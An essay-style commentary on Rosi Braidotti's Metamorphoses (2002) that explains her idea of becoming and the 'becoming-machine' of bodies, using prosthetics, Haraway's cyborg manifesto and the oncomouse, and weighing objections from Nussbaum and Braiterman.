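# Rosi Braidotti's Metamorphoses (2002) and the "becoming-machine" of bodies

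## What is Metamorphoses about, and what does Braidotti mean by "becoming"?

*Metamorphoses: Towards a Materialist Theory of Becoming* is a work of feminist philosophy by Rosi Braidotti, published by Polity Press in 2002. It is about how new technology, migration and feminism change people's bodies and identities, and how a philosopher can describe that change while it is still going on. Braidotti is an Italian-born philosopher who grew up in Australia, took her doctorate at the Sorbonne in 1981 and became a professor at Utrecht in 1988, according to Helena Ferreira's review of the book, *Braidotti, R (2002). Metamorphoses* (2015). In *On reading "Transpositions"*, Clare Hemmings (2010) treats *Metamorphoses* as the middle part of a trilogy that began with *Nomadic Subjects* (1994) and ended with *Transpositions* (2006). Braidotti further developed the ideas about the non-human from *Metamorphoses*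 in *The Posthuman* (2013).

The research for *Metamorphoses* goes back to a 1995 sabbatical, which Braidotti (2002) says she spent at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with the historian Joan Scott as her mentor. According to the publisher's abstract, feminists had flirted with postmodern thinking in the 1980s, but by the time the book came out they had mostly turned away from poststructuralism, a French movement whose members doubted that the self, or meaning, rests on any fixed foundation. Braidotti wanted to put poststructuralism back on the feminist agenda.

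She does so in five chapters and a short epilogue. Chapter 1 reopens the question of sexual difference, drawing mainly on the Belgian-born philosopher Luce Irigaray. In chapter 2, Braidotti gives a feminist reading of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, agreeing with him in some places and disagreeing in others. Chapter 3 is about animals and insects, and its main case is a novel by the Brazilian writer Clarice Lispector. Chapter 4, "Cyber-teratologies" (teratology is the study of bodily malformations), is about the monsters of science fiction and horror. Chapter 5 is about the "becoming-machine", Braidotti's name for the change in embodied people who live in mutual dependence with technology.

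In the Prologue, Braidotti sets out the two questions behind the book. The first is what we want to become. She asks this instead of the classical question of who we are because she thinks theorists are better at things than at processes. They find it far simpler to think about A, or about B as not-A, than about what goes on between them. The second question, which she calls the red thread through all her books, is whether the idea of difference can be freed from ranking. In European thought, she argues, "to be different from means to be worth less than". She wants to treat difference as neither a defect nor an essence, so simply praising it is not enough. By 2000, she notes, the French National Front and Italy's Northern League were also praising difference, in the form of fixed national or regional identities that excluded other people.

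### Becoming and the terms around it

Braidotti takes the word "becoming" from Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari. It means a change that comes from connecting with something else, through closeness and an exchange that alters whoever takes part. The steps of becoming, she writes, are "neither reproduction nor imitation". Lispector's *The Passion According to G.H.* illustrates this. A well-off sculptor goes into her housemaid's room and meets a cockroach. She neither imitates the insect nor turns into one, but the contact strips away her social identity until she is, in a phrase of Braidotti's that Ferreira quotes, "intelligent flesh that can think and remember".

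Chapter 1 gives a less exotic example, Diana, Princess of Wales. Braidotti was interested more in what Diana was becoming than in what she was, and thinks this unfinished quality explains much of the public's fascination with her.

Braidotti uses Diana again in her example of a *cartography*, her term for a politically informed reading of the present. A cartography locates people in space and time, and it is supposed to show who holds power over whom. If she had to map the European body at the end of the 1990s, she writes, she would pick the public reaction to Diana's death and the nameless bodies of thousands of asylum seekers in the European Union, which she calls two sides of the same coin. A society saturated with media images makes Diana endlessly visible and gives the refugees a kind of over-exposed anonymity.

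A *figuration* is an image of the subject that does this mapping. The nomad is Braidotti's own figuration, and another is the cyborg, the hybrid of organism and machine that Donna Haraway made into a political figure. The *nomadic subject* is Braidotti's model of the self: changing, many-layered and formed by its relations, yet embodied and accountable for its position. In *A Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism* (2005), she describes a nomadic European as someone in transit between several identities but anchored enough in one history to accept responsibility for it. Her best illustration is a caravan of feminist activists who in 2002 travelled across the borders of the former Yugoslavia, through the sites of the war's atrocities. These women moved between countries and allegiances to face what had happened in particular places. The epigraph of *Metamorphoses*, Virginia Woolf's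 "I am rooted, but I flow," fits this sense of nomadism, which has little to do with rootlessness.

The body keeps the nomad rooted. This idea is part of *enfleshed materialism*, the view that thought and selfhood must be understood through the living, sexed body. Braidotti says she wants to think "through the body, not in a flight away from it", and she places herself in a French line that runs from the eighteenth-century materialists to Michel Foucault, Irigaray and Deleuze. In chapter 1, she writes that an estimated two million American women have silicone breast implants, most of which leak or cause other trouble. Braidotti wants one account to cover both the leaks, which a critic who treated beauty only as a matter of images would miss, and why so many women wanted the operation, which a surgeon who looked only at tissue would not explain.

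### Why a figuration is "no metaphor"

Several critics had charged that talk of nomads turns other people's misery into a metaphor. Braidotti replies sharply in the Prologue that being homeless, an exile, an illegal immigrant or a victim of rape in the Bosnian war "is no metaphor". Having no passport and having too many are both ways of being mobile, but they are not equivalent, and a theorist learns nothing by merely calling both "nomadic". She treats these as historical positions, "history tattooed on your body", and notes that some people die because of them.

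Braidotti's distinction between metaphor and figuration is partly about the speaker. Someone who uses a metaphor borrows another person's condition to embellish the description of her own. To use a figuration, as Braidotti defines it, the speaker must first account for her own location, including the advantages she has stopped noticing. Braidotti adds that nobody can do this alone, because one's own location is too familiar to see. White feminists, she says, saw the limits of theirs only through the writing of black women.

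This is a good rule for using images, though it does not quite show that they are not metaphors. Braidotti's own usage has shifted. In 1994 she called nomadic shifts "a performative metaphor", in a passage quoted in *The Orchid, the Wasp and the Text*, a book chapter on Deleuze and feminism. Zachary Braiterman, a professor of religion at Syracuse University and one of her more sympathetic readers, takes the figures in the way she forbids. In *Metamorphoses & Trans-Human Becomings (Rosi Braidotti)* (2016), a post on the blog Jewish Philosophy Place, he calls her women, insects and machines figures "nothing more and nothing less", a kind of mask-work in which people act out what it might be like to be something else. "No metaphor" is probably best read as an ethical demand on the writer, and a weaker claim about language than it sounds.

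The demand rests on Braidotti's view of power. She uses two Latin words that go back to Spinoza, *potestas* for power that restricts and *potentia* for power that enables. In her 2005 article she credits Foucault with the insight that power is always both. The same position can involve both at once. Border regimes confine people displaced by war within the former Yugoslavia, but crossing those borders also gave the women's caravan a public to address. A map of *potestas* alone would be a list of injuries, and a map of *potentia* alone would be propaganda for globalisation. Braidotti asks for both because she wants a cartography to show where resistance is possible.

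### Deleuze and Irigaray

Braidotti takes from Deleuze the idea that a self changes by connecting, along with his attack on the conscious, rational individual as the model of the subject. She takes from Irigaray the claim that this supposedly neutral individual was male all along. Irigaray argues that Western philosophers built their picture of thought around a masculine standard and treated woman only as its mirror or its lack, so the feminine is still largely a possibility that women have yet to work out for themselves.

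The two do not obviously fit together, and Irigaray herself thought they did not. *The Orchid, the Wasp and the Text* sets out her objections, which are serious. She argued that if everybody dissolves into multiplicity, the specific situation of women is lost. Worse, giving up a fixed identity is a luxury for those who have had one, and women cannot take apart a self they were never allowed to have. She also disliked Deleuze and Guattari's vocabulary of machines, which she associated with a technocratic tradition that had excluded women. The American critic Alice Jardine added in 1985 that "becoming-woman", which Deleuze and Guattari treat as the first step in every other becoming, makes real women disappear while men continue to appropriate the feminine.

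Braidotti accepts much of this. Deleuze hopes to finally overcome sexual difference, but she argues in *Kvinna-i-tillblivelse. Könsskillnaden på nytt*, the Swedish version of her essay on becoming-woman, that one cannot deconstruct a subjectivity one has never fully controlled. In *Metamorphoses* she finds his account of becoming-insect inadequate for the same reason: he writes as if it made no difference whether a man or a woman undergoes it. She keeps the process of becoming but lets men and women enter it from different places. She puts this most clearly in her 2005 article, where she writes that members of the majority and members of minorities must both loosen their ties to their existing identities, but "in dissymmetrical ways", each according to their own history.

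Braidotti argues in the Prologue that Deleuze and Irigaray are compatible because both replace the disembodied rational subject with one immersed in power, knowledge and desire. She is right, and this is enough for an alliance, but the two still disagree about sexual difference, which Deleuze regards as something to pass through and Irigaray as something to build. Braidotti sides with Irigaray on that point and with Deleuze on nearly everything else about change. She seems to know that she is being selective, since she calls her route a zigzag and, in Electra's interview *In the First Person*, puts Deleuze first among her debts and adds only "some" of Irigaray, from before Irigaray "became too spiritualistic".

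### The quarrel with Nussbaum

Braidotti knows that if the self has no single core, it is unclear who is responsible for anything and in whose name anyone protests. She calls "so what?" questions "a welcome relief" in critical theory, but says the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom she describes as self-righteous and a neo-liberal, has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Braidotti replies that a non-unitary view of the self need not lead to relativism or "social anarchy", and that searching for new images of the subject is not political resignation.

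The Prologue cites Nussbaum only by the year 1999, but the charges match *The Professor of Parody*, her New Republic essay of that year attacking the philosopher Judith Butler. Braidotti does not appear in it. Nussbaum complains that American feminist theorists had stopped working on rape law, domestic violence and women's wages and had taken up a "verbal and symbolic politics" instead. "Hungry women are not fed by this," she writes. Butler holds that gender is a repeated performance, with no self standing behind it, and that people can resist by performing it oddly. Nussbaum asks where the ability to resist comes from if power has made the whole self, and what the resistance is for. A libertarian student of hers wanted to know why he could not use the same ideas to resist taxes or anti-discrimination laws. Nussbaum thinks Butler has no answer, because an answer would need norms of justice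 and human dignity, which Butler declines to state.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Braidotti. Nussbaum reads Butler as a pessimist who expects the structures of power to stay as they are, whereas Braidotti thinks they are already changing and wants to steer the change. Braidotti also doesn't see resistance as a private performance. She says new kinds of subject are always "a collective enterprise", and she discusses refugees and sweatshop workers from the start. "Neo-liberal" is a poor description of Nussbaum's essay, which asks for stronger laws on behalf of the poor and the beaten.

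The student's question is harder to dismiss. Braidotti asks in the Prologue what "values, norms and criteria" nomadic subjectivity can offer, and her immediate answer is that readers should settle in public debate whether new figurations are adequate. Yet she already relies on a norm when she distinguishes her own praise of difference from the National Front's, which she condemns because it ranks and excludes. Nussbaum would agree with that judgment but ask for the principle behind it. Later in the book Braidotti proposes an ethics of joy, affirmation and sustainability, where sustainability means how much change a person can undergo and still endure. But Braiterman, who has read those pages closely, finds that she raises the questions of violence and of how far to go without really answering them. So Braidotti is right that a non-unitary self does not entail relativism, but she has shown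 less about what rules relativism out.

### Does the style help?

Nussbaum also objected to the prose. She wrote that Butler's books have an "extremely high ratio of names to explanations", and that their obscurity intimidates readers into assuming depth. Braidotti defends her own style against such objections in advance. She warns that it may strike academic readers as "allusive or associative", and she accepts the risk of sounding incoherent at times. She thinks it would be contradictory to attack linear, either-or thinking in linear, either-or prose. She also dislikes it when critics write as judges, a tone she thinks feminists have picked up from the academy.

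The first reason is weak because a clear sentence can describe something muddled. Braidotti shows this herself, since the passages that best support her case, on A and B or on the two kinds of passport, are also the plainest. Where she is allusive, Nussbaum's complaint about names often fits. In one sentence in chapter 1, Braidotti lists eight post-colonial and anti-racist thinkers, from Gayatri Spivak to Floya Anthias, and says only that their work helps to illuminate "the paradoxes of the present".

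The second reason is stronger, and the reviews support it to some extent. Braiterman compares reading Braidotti to reading comic books or science fiction, largely as praise. He admires her feel for weirdness and the new philosophical figures that come out of it. The bookseller Powell's quotes Kevin Pelletier's review in Cultural Critique, which calls the book "highly stylized, and imaginatively written", but a line chosen to sell books is weak evidence. Ferreira is sympathetic throughout, but she mostly restates the chapters in Braidotti's own vocabulary, which suggests that the claims are hard to restate in other terms and test.

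This drawback is clearest in her account of becoming itself. Braiterman notices that Braidotti wants the self to dissolve into its surroundings, to "become imperceptible", but also to endure as human. He cannot find where she reconciles the two, so he has to propose a solution for her, that the dissolving is theatrical. In the Prologue, Braidotti compares the book to the rope of a bungee-jumper, who makes quick trips into the void and always bounces back to safety. The image vividly conveys what she hopes for, but it doesn't explain how the self could dissolve and still endure.

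## What is the "becoming-machine" of bodies?

So many people already rely on devices to hear, walk or stay alive that technology is a good test of whether a self can dissolve into its surroundings and still endure. Braidotti takes up this question in chapter 5 of *Metamorphoses*, "Meta(l)morphoses: the Becoming-Machine". As with Lispector's cockroach, becoming-machine involves neither imitating a machine nor turning into one.

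Braidotti had already used the pun in the chapter's title for a journal article, *Meta(l)morphoses* (1997), and she was still using the term "becoming-machine" in her essay *The Posthuman as Becoming-Machine* (2016). She explains much of the vocabulary in *Affirming the Affirmative* (2005–06), an article she extracted from *Transpositions*.

### The machinic

In Deleuze and Guattari, *machinic* refers to the capacity of any living thing to connect with outside forces, not to anything mechanical or high-tech. In 2005–06 Braidotti warned against treating their machines "as metaphors for advanced technologies". She says the model works just as well for animals, plants and viruses, and has something "raw and territorial" about it because it ties each living being to the earth. She also thinks people were hasty in calling the internet a "rhizome", Deleuze and Guattari's botanical image for a network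 that spreads sideways without a centre.

Deleuze and Guattari's best-known example is a pair of living things, the orchid and the wasp in the title of *The Orchid, the Wasp and the Text*. Some orchids have flowers that resemble a female wasp, and a male wasp that tries to mate with one carries its pollen to the next. The wasp works as part of the orchid's reproductive system, and the orchid has a place in the wasp's sexual life. Each does something it could not do alone, without turning into the other.

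Braidotti finds the same sort of alliance inside the human body. In 2005–06 she described the human organism as "neither wholly human, as a person, nor just an organism", and said it combines elements from different stages of evolution, as if it lived in several time zones at once. This is easiest to understand alongside the work of the biologist Lynn Margulis, in which Braidotti hears echoes of Deleuze. Margulis argued that mitochondria, which supply human cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Biologists now agree, which means that human bodies were partnerships with something foreign long before they contained machines such as pacemakers.

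If everything alive is machinic, technology looks like a new partner for the body rather than a fall from some natural state, which helps Braidotti. But calling all life machinic doesn't explain what is special about living with computers or artificial hips. For that, she needs a claim about technology in particular.

### Mutual dependence and the "meta(l)morphosis"

In a separate 2002 article, Braidotti called the body "part animal, part machine". She dated the habit of opposing the two to the eighteenth century and thought it had become inadequate because science and technology had "reached right into the most intimate layers of the living organism".

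Braidotti's examples in chapter 1 of *Metamorphoses* are more everyday. She lists answering machines, pagers and portable phones, which extend hearing and memory, then microwave ovens, freezers, electric toothbrushes and frozen embryos. The list is odd because a toothbrush barely changes its owner, whereas a frozen embryo can change when, or whether, she has a child. Antibiotics, which Braidotti mentions on the same page, are perhaps a better example than either. People came to rely on them, and then tuberculosis, which doctors thought they had beaten, came back. Braidotti says that our immune system "has adjusted to the antibiotics", though it is the bacteria that have adjusted. People who use antibiotics now live among different microbes than their grandparents did, and they cannot get the old ones back by giving up the drugs.

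Braidotti calls this kind of change "meta(l)morphosis", adding "metal" to "metamorphosis". In 2005–06 she described the link between flesh and machine as "a bond of mutual dependence" and said it had become impossible to distinguish bodies from their technological extensions. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong, because a surgeon replacing a pacemaker knows where the heart ends. The defensible version is that nobody could describe how the patient lives without mentioning the pacemaker.

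The word "mutual" is harder to defend. One of Braidotti's biological models in 2005–06 is the virus or parasite, which she takes from the critic Steven Shaviro and calls "an inspiring model" of symbiosis. Biologists do count parasitism as symbiosis, so her usage is not wrong, but a virus depends on a host that seldom needs it. The dependence is also one-way with most devices. Someone has to charge a phone, but a flat battery is a problem only for the owner. The bond looks more mutual if "technology" includes the companies, clinics and workers who supply it, since they depend on its users. That reading would also suit Braidotti's politics, because it raises the question of who profits.

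### Why more options are not enough

For Braidotti, a becoming also requires a change in kind, not just in quantity, so depending on many devices is not enough. In *Metamorphoses* she writes that the differences multiplying under late capitalism leave the dominant group's power intact. The centre "merely becomes fragmented" and continues to dominate. She repeated the passage almost unchanged in German in *Die materielle Grundlage virtueller Subjektivität* (2005). In *Affirming the Affirmative* she illustrates the point by listing fat-free ice cream and alcohol-free beer alongside "feminism without women" and "multiculturalism without ending racism".

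She applies this distinction to Donald Morton's essay "Birth of the Cyberqueer" (cited in a 1999 edition). On Braidotti's reading, Morton treats Deleuze and Guattari's body-machines as a space of sexual deregulation "where anything goes", in which the machine stands for a sexuality free of norms and of the family drama that Freud put at the root of desire. She objects on political grounds that a consumer economy readily supplies "a thousand little sexes", each with its own club, music, hairstyle and drug. Companies already make money by selling lifestyles and identities, and Deleuze and Guattari criticized the individualism that goes with this. She also objects on conceptual grounds that Deleuze never thought having more identities amounted to a different way of being a subject.

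The test of any change is how it affects a person's connections with others. If someone who had two identities to choose from now has twenty, but still thinks of herself as a separate individual picking what suits her, only the number of options has changed. According to Braidotti in 2005–06, a change in kind comes from removing "the obstacle of self-centred individualism", so that a person's interests take in a wider community, including its non-human members.

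Braidotti's criticism doesn't fit Morton well. He was a Marxist critic of queer theory who described this free-floating desire in order to attack it, so his position is closer to hers than she acknowledges. The phrase "a thousand tiny sexes" also comes from Deleuze and Guattari's own *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), so the reading she dislikes has at least some support in their text.

A more serious difficulty is that the test only works for someone who knows how the people in question live. A man who found one of those clubs in the 1990s may have met people there who nursed him when he was ill. That is clearly a change in his relations with others, but nobody could detect it from the music and the haircuts. Braidotti partly admits this at the end of the 2005–06 article, where she asks how we can tell different kinds of transformation apart and answers that we need "more accurate cartographies".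 That is a fair answer, but it means that a critic who uses the distinction knows what to look for and still has to do most of the judging.

### How much a body can take

Braidotti also wants the change to be one that a person can survive, and she uses the term *sustainability* for this. In a 2005–06 article she asked "how far we can go without cracking", and how much of the transformations now under way our bodies can take. The word comes from environmental policy, and the acknowledgements in *Metamorphoses* mention a 1996 symposium in Frankfurt on sustainability as a concept for social science. She keeps the ecological meaning too, since in the same article a sustainable subject takes responsibility for the environments she lives in. Spinoza's idea that every living thing strives to go on existing connects the two meanings. Someone who wrecks her own body or the surroundings that feed it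 has failed at this.

The concept of sustainability implies a limit but does not specify where it lies. Braidotti writes of "active experimentations with new thresholds", which suggests that people find the limit by approaching it. This works when the body gives some warning and the damage heals, as in training for a marathon, but it is a bad way to find the safe dose of a drug. With many of the technologies she has in mind, such as implants, people cannot rely on either warning or healing.

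### An illustration: the prosthetic leg

One example, which is not Braidotti's own, is a woman who has lost a leg above the knee and walks on an artificial one.

A woman with a prosthetic leg would ordinarily be described as a person using a tool, which is mostly true but leaves a lot out. She wanted to get to work before the amputation and still does, and the leg serves that purpose. At night she takes it off and is still herself. But her hips and back have had to adapt to a new gait, and the socket needs refitting because the stump changes shape. She also notices wet leaves and the height of kerbs, which she used to ignore.

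The woman still depends on her body, because however advanced the leg is, she cannot use it on a day when her skin won't bear the pressure of the socket. An enthusiast for technology might say instead that she has begun to leave the flesh behind, and that better components will in time replace the parts of her that tire and age. That view is a small example of what Braidotti calls techno-transcendence, the fantasy of escaping the body through machines.

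Describing the woman as a case of becoming-machine starts from her connections with the prosthetic leg, the technician who adjusts it and the pavement. These now work together, and what she can do depends on all of them. Buying a second leg for running would give her another option, which is a change in quantity. Her relations with others would change in kind if she came to see that her walking had always depended on other people and on how they built the street, and joined wheelchair users in campaigning for ramps. For her, sustainability is partly the number of hours she can wear the leg before her skin breaks down.

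On page 224 of *Metamorphoses*, Braidotti quotes the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who walks on an artificial leg: "Prosthetically enabled I am, nonetheless, not a cyborg." Sobchack adds that, unlike the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, she has not forgotten that her flesh is finite, and she has no desire to escape it. Zachary Braiterman reproduces the passage in his post on Jewish Philosophy Place.

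Sobchack's statement is good evidence against the story that technology lets people escape the body. It is weaker evidence that "becoming-machine" is a better description than tool use, since someone who regarded her prosthetic leg as a piece of equipment could agree with every word. Sobchack also seems to use "cyborg" differently from Braidotti. In chapter 1, Braidotti describes a cyborg as an embodied person structurally connected to technology, which plainly includes Sobchack, while Sobchack seems to mean someone who would like to be rid of her body. "Becoming-machine" is probably the better term for what they agree on, that a person can depend on a device and still care about her flesh.

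### Braiterman's objections

Braiterman thinks some of the book's most interesting pages are those where Braidotti tempers the hype about animals and machines that her own work draws on (he cites pages 224, 227–9 and 243). They lead him to ask whether she wants people actually to become machines, or only to live alongside them on happier terms. If the latter, he says, she continues a long tradition of trying to harmonise humans and machines, going back to the historian of technology Lewis Mumford and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He suggests calling this "posthuman humanism".

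Braidotti has a decent answer. Her definition of becoming rules out turning into a machine, but she does not mean make-believe either, and in 2005–06 she insisted on the "literal-ness" of the relations between forces. The woman's gait has literally changed, and so has what she relies on to cross a road. This is more convincing than Braiterman's proposal that the becoming is theatrical, because an amputee learning to walk is not playing a part. His label still fits, though. He reports that on page 230 she declines to reduce the person to a biological or cybernetic datum, and any humanist would agree. She differs from traditional humanists mainly in denying that human beings were ever self-contained.

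Braidotti does less well on the conflict between dissolving the self and enduring as one. By Braiterman's account, the Epilogue (pages 264–70) closes on a picture of the human self as "half-gone, but still enduring", which is touching but only restates the problem. Deleuze and Guattari come closer to a solution in a line used as an epigraph in *The Orchid, the Wasp and the Text*. They write that the aim is to reach the point where it no longer matters whether one says "I", which they distinguish from no longer saying it. The living body and its habits could therefore endure while the importance of being a separate "I" faded. This fits well with Braidotti's 2005–06 account of consciousness, in which it is a way of "synchronising the multiple differences" within a person, and so more like a coordinator of the self than its core.

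This describes the woman with the prosthetic leg rather well on a good day, when she walks without wondering whether she or the leg is doing it. But when the socket blisters her, "I" matters a great deal, because she is the one in pain and has to decide whether to stop. Sustainability therefore requires the self again when things go wrong, since somebody has to judge that she has had enough. Braidotti can accept this, but then the self dissolves only while things are going well.

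Braiterman makes a related criticism. He thinks Braidotti passes too quickly over suffering that cripples people for life when she tells readers to embrace trauma "however difficult and at times painful". He also recalls Simone de Beauvoir's suspicion, in *The Second Sex*, that people who long to lose themselves in the Whole are running away from their freedom. The point about suffering applies to both prosthetics and the ecstatic parts of *Metamorphoses*, but Beauvoir's charge applies less to prosthetics, where hardly anyone seeks the change.

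Braiterman's strongest objection is about privilege. He suggests that only people who feel safe can look forward to radical change with joy. He returns to Lispector's sculptor, who lives on the top floor of a luxurious apartment block and, on Braidotti's reading, gains everything and loses nothing by her encounter with the cockroach. Braidotti presents the sculptor's entry into the maid's room as a crossing of class boundaries, but Braiterman sees an employer invading a woman's privacy. He adds that becoming a minority is a privilege of the majority, because a gentile can "become" Jewish as an adventure, while Jews already are Jewish and have to live with it.

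Braidotti's account includes the poor. In chapter 1 she counts the underpaid women and children in offshore factories as cyborgs alongside fighter pilots, and says that the workers' sweat fuels the technological revolution. In her German article of 2005, she borrows a distinction from the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva between people who travel the world as if they owned it and people who live in refugee camps, resettlement colonies and reserves, having lost their mobility even where they had roots.

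But this shows that Braidotti sees the inequality, which Braiterman need not deny. He doubts that the people it disadvantages could welcome their transformation. A factory worker depends on the assembly line for her living, the owners depend on her labour, and the work alters her back and her eyesight. She is as good an example of the becoming-machine as the woman with the leg if mutual dependence is the test, but hardly an example if the change has to be one in kind, since nothing in the arrangement reduces anyone's power over her. Braidotti would need to say what could turn the first situation into the second, and the likely answers are ordinary ones, like wages, hours and a say in how fast the line runs.

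Sustainability could help with this, because how much a body can take depends on rest, medical care and money as well as physical constitution. Braidotti's wording makes this easy to miss. She asks how much "our bodies" can take, but "our" covers people with very different limits, and those closest to their limits usually have the least control over the pace.

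## How does Braidotti read Haraway's cyborg and technological bodies?

Braidotti's main figure for this inequality between bodies is the cyborg, which she takes from Donna Haraway, an American biologist turned historian of science. Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in the journal Socialist Review in 1985, and a later revision is available as Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (2016). In chapter 1 of *Metamorphoses*, Braidotti says she will return to Haraway in chapter 5. Braidotti's *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2006), an essay on Haraway, explains where the two agree and disagree.

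### Haraway's manifesto

Haraway finds cyborgs (short for "cybernetic organisms") in science fiction, but also in hospitals and in the armed forces, whose computerised command systems took up $84 billion of the American defence budget in 1984. She was writing for socialists and feminists. She thought most of them saw technology as a form of domination and opposed it by appealing to a natural body. Haraway thinks they cannot go back to that body, because three boundaries that used to define it have broken down.

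Haraway describes the breakdown of three boundaries. The first is between humans and animals, since language, tool use and social behaviour no longer separate them convincingly. The second is between organisms and machines. Older machines could not move or design themselves, but Haraway writes of newer ones, "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." The third is between the physical and the non-physical. Microelectronic devices are nearly invisible and work by signals, so owners can move them almost anywhere. Haraway adds that people are much less fluid, and that the devices' mobility has meant immense pain in Detroit and Singapore.

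Haraway calls the form of power suited to such a world the *informatics of domination*. Her two-column list pairs old terms with their replacements: labour with robotics, reproduction with replication, and "white capitalist patriarchy" with the informatics of domination itself. Where people under the old order justified a woman's position by what they took to be her nature, managers under the new one treat everything, including human beings, as components that they can take apart and connect to anything that shares a common code. These managers care more about how fast things flow between a component and the rest of the system than about what the component is.

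Haraway gives an economic example, the "homework economy", a term she borrows from Richard Gordon. In this economy, employers reorganise work, whether men or women do it, so that it resembles the jobs that only women used to do. Workers become easy to replace and have to accept hours that make "a mockery of a limited workday". Haraway says that the new technologies made this possible but did not cause it.

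Haraway calls her cyborg an "ironic political myth". She uses irony to mean holding on to incompatible things because both are true. A cyborg world could be the final imposition of control on the planet, or one in which people no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines, and she wants her readers to see both possibilities at once. She describes the cyborg as the illegitimate child of militarism and capitalism, but adds that such children are often unfaithful to their origins. Haraway denies that women share a female nature, and her myth is political because it offers them a way to act together without one. Her model is the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear alliance that brought together witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists.

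### A philosopher of the body

Braidotti reads Haraway as a Continental philosopher, even though Haraway is an American biologist who writes about missiles and microchips. Braidotti places her in the line of Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher of medicine, who held that any theory of the subject must take the subject's living body into account. Haraway was not on the list of French materialists in the Prologue to *Metamorphoses*, and Braidotti grants that she uses the language of science more than that of philosophy. But Haraway asks what new kinds of bodies people are making now, and that question belongs to Canguilhem's tradition. Braidotti also compares her with Gaston Bachelard, who held that dreams and imagination play a part in scientific work.

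The manifesto supports this reading only in part. Haraway does describe people as "both material and opaque", but she also says that organisms have, in a sense, ceased to exist for biologists, who now study "biotic components" that process information. The science-fiction scholar Csicsery-Ronay (1998), in *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, develops this second idea, calling Haraway's cyborg "a systems being" whose awareness need not belong to any fixed body and whose network matters more than its own survival. The cyborg of *Metamorphoses*, by contrast, is an embodied person who can get tired. Braidotti has therefore changed the figure somewhat, and this vulnerable body makes it better suited to her purposes.

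### More up to date than Foucault?

Michel Foucault described how prisons, schools and factories trained obedient bodies, and how states came to manage the life of whole populations, which he called biopower. Haraway dismisses this as "a flaccid premonition of cyborg politics", and Braidotti largely agrees. Braidotti says Foucault had in mind the factories of the early twentieth century, while Haraway knows the new technologies at first hand and sees that power now works through networks and communications. She adds that Foucault's account is centred on men, and cites Deleuze's remark that his diagrams of power describe what we have already ceased to be.

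The contrast between Haraway and Foucault is too sharp, although Haraway is the better guide to how a company can move its production from Detroit to Singapore. Haraway lists a change from eugenics to population control, but Foucault had already written about the management of birth rates in 1976. His older account of discipline still applies too, since an electronics plant with shifts, supervisors and quotas is the sort of place he described. Braidotti seems to know this. In her German article of 2005, she calls him one of the most interesting theorists of biopower and says, in the present tense, that all technologies tie bodies into relations of power. And if every map describes the recent past, as she says in 2006, Haraway's will also go out of date.

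### The Terminator and the workers

Braidotti thinks there is more than one kind of technological body. In *Metamorphoses*, she counts both fighter pilots and factory workers as cyborgs. She also writes that the cyborg evokes the "triumphant charge" of Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator together with the frail bodies of the workers whose sweat fuels the technological revolution, and adds, "One does not stir without the other." She repeats the contrast and this sentence in an article of the same year, *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet* (2002), where she mentions the workers' blood as well as their sweat.

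The Terminator is not a cyborg by Braidotti's own definition, because he is a robot covered in living tissue. She uses him as an image of the technological body, which film audiences picture as muscular and nearly indestructible. They seldom picture the people who assemble the electronics. Contrasting him with these workers is a good use of a figuration, because it shows whom the usual image leaves out.

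Braidotti's sentence "One does not stir without the other" is less exact, because it suggests that the two depend on each other equally. A fighter pilot cannot take off without the chips in the aircraft, but the woman who assembles chips could make a living assembling them for radios or washing machines. The pilot depends on her work more than she depends on his, yet he has far more power and status. The relationship is therefore worse for the workers than Braidotti's sentence suggests.

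In the 2002 article Braidotti also discusses people whom the new technology hardly reaches. She says that goods circulate freely but people do not, and that access to the high-tech world depends on gender, age and ethnicity. She supports this by claiming that hardly 20 per cent of the world's households have electricity, but the true share was nearer three-quarters. Her point holds much better for modems, which she mentions in the same sentence.

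Nothing in the contrast suggests that the workers could do something about their position. Braidotti calls the cyborg "an empowering political myth of resistance", yet in her own image the Terminator has all the strength and the workers only sweat. Haraway gives the workers a larger part. She suggests, with some irony, that women making chips in Asia might be among those who show others how to organise, along with the anti-nuclear protesters who danced in a Californian jail. This is more a hope than a finding, but Haraway at least treats the workers as people who might act. By her own standard Braidotti should do the same, since she demands that a cartography record enabling as well as restricting power.

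Braidotti attributes her own concern with invisibility to Haraway. In 2006 she writes that Haraway suggests the new technologies have "cannibalised" women, who have disappeared from view as social agents. In the corresponding passage of the manifesto, however, Haraway describes the old dualisms, such as mind and body or nature and culture, as cannibalised. She says nearly the opposite about women, whom she describes as integrated into the world system and exploited by it.

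### The oncomouse

The oncomouse is an even more unequal technological body. Researchers genetically altered this laboratory mouse to develop cancer readily, and the US Patent Office granted Harvard a patent on it in 1988. Braidotti calls it the first patented animal in the world and "the techno-body par excellence", because it exists to move between the laboratory and the market. It also blurs the distinction between what is born and what is made.

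In a 1997 book that Braidotti quotes, Haraway calls the mouse her sibling and, whatever its sex, her sister. Braidotti reads the mouse as a victim and scapegoat, a Christ-like figure that "sacrifices herself" to help cure breast cancer. Calling the mouse a sister acknowledges a debt, because a woman who benefits from cancer research is already connected to these animals, whether or not she thinks about them.

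But "sacrifices herself" is the wrong verb, because the mouse does not offer anything. Researchers give it a disease and kill it, and a company sells it. There may be good reasons for this, but anyone who wants to take responsibility for the practice, as both Haraway and Braidotti do, should start by saying who does what to whom.

### Where Haraway and Braidotti differ

Haraway distrusts psychoanalysis. In the manifesto she objects to its story of an original unity with the mother that every person must lose, and her cyborg has no such origin. Braidotti agrees that psychoanalysts' picture of the unconscious is conservative and centred on the family, but she thinks it describes the existing culture rather well. She does not blame them for "bringing the bad news", and disagrees with them only when they say that male dominance is necessary and cannot change. The unconscious matters for her project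 because people often cling to identities that harm them, and a theory without it has trouble explaining why.

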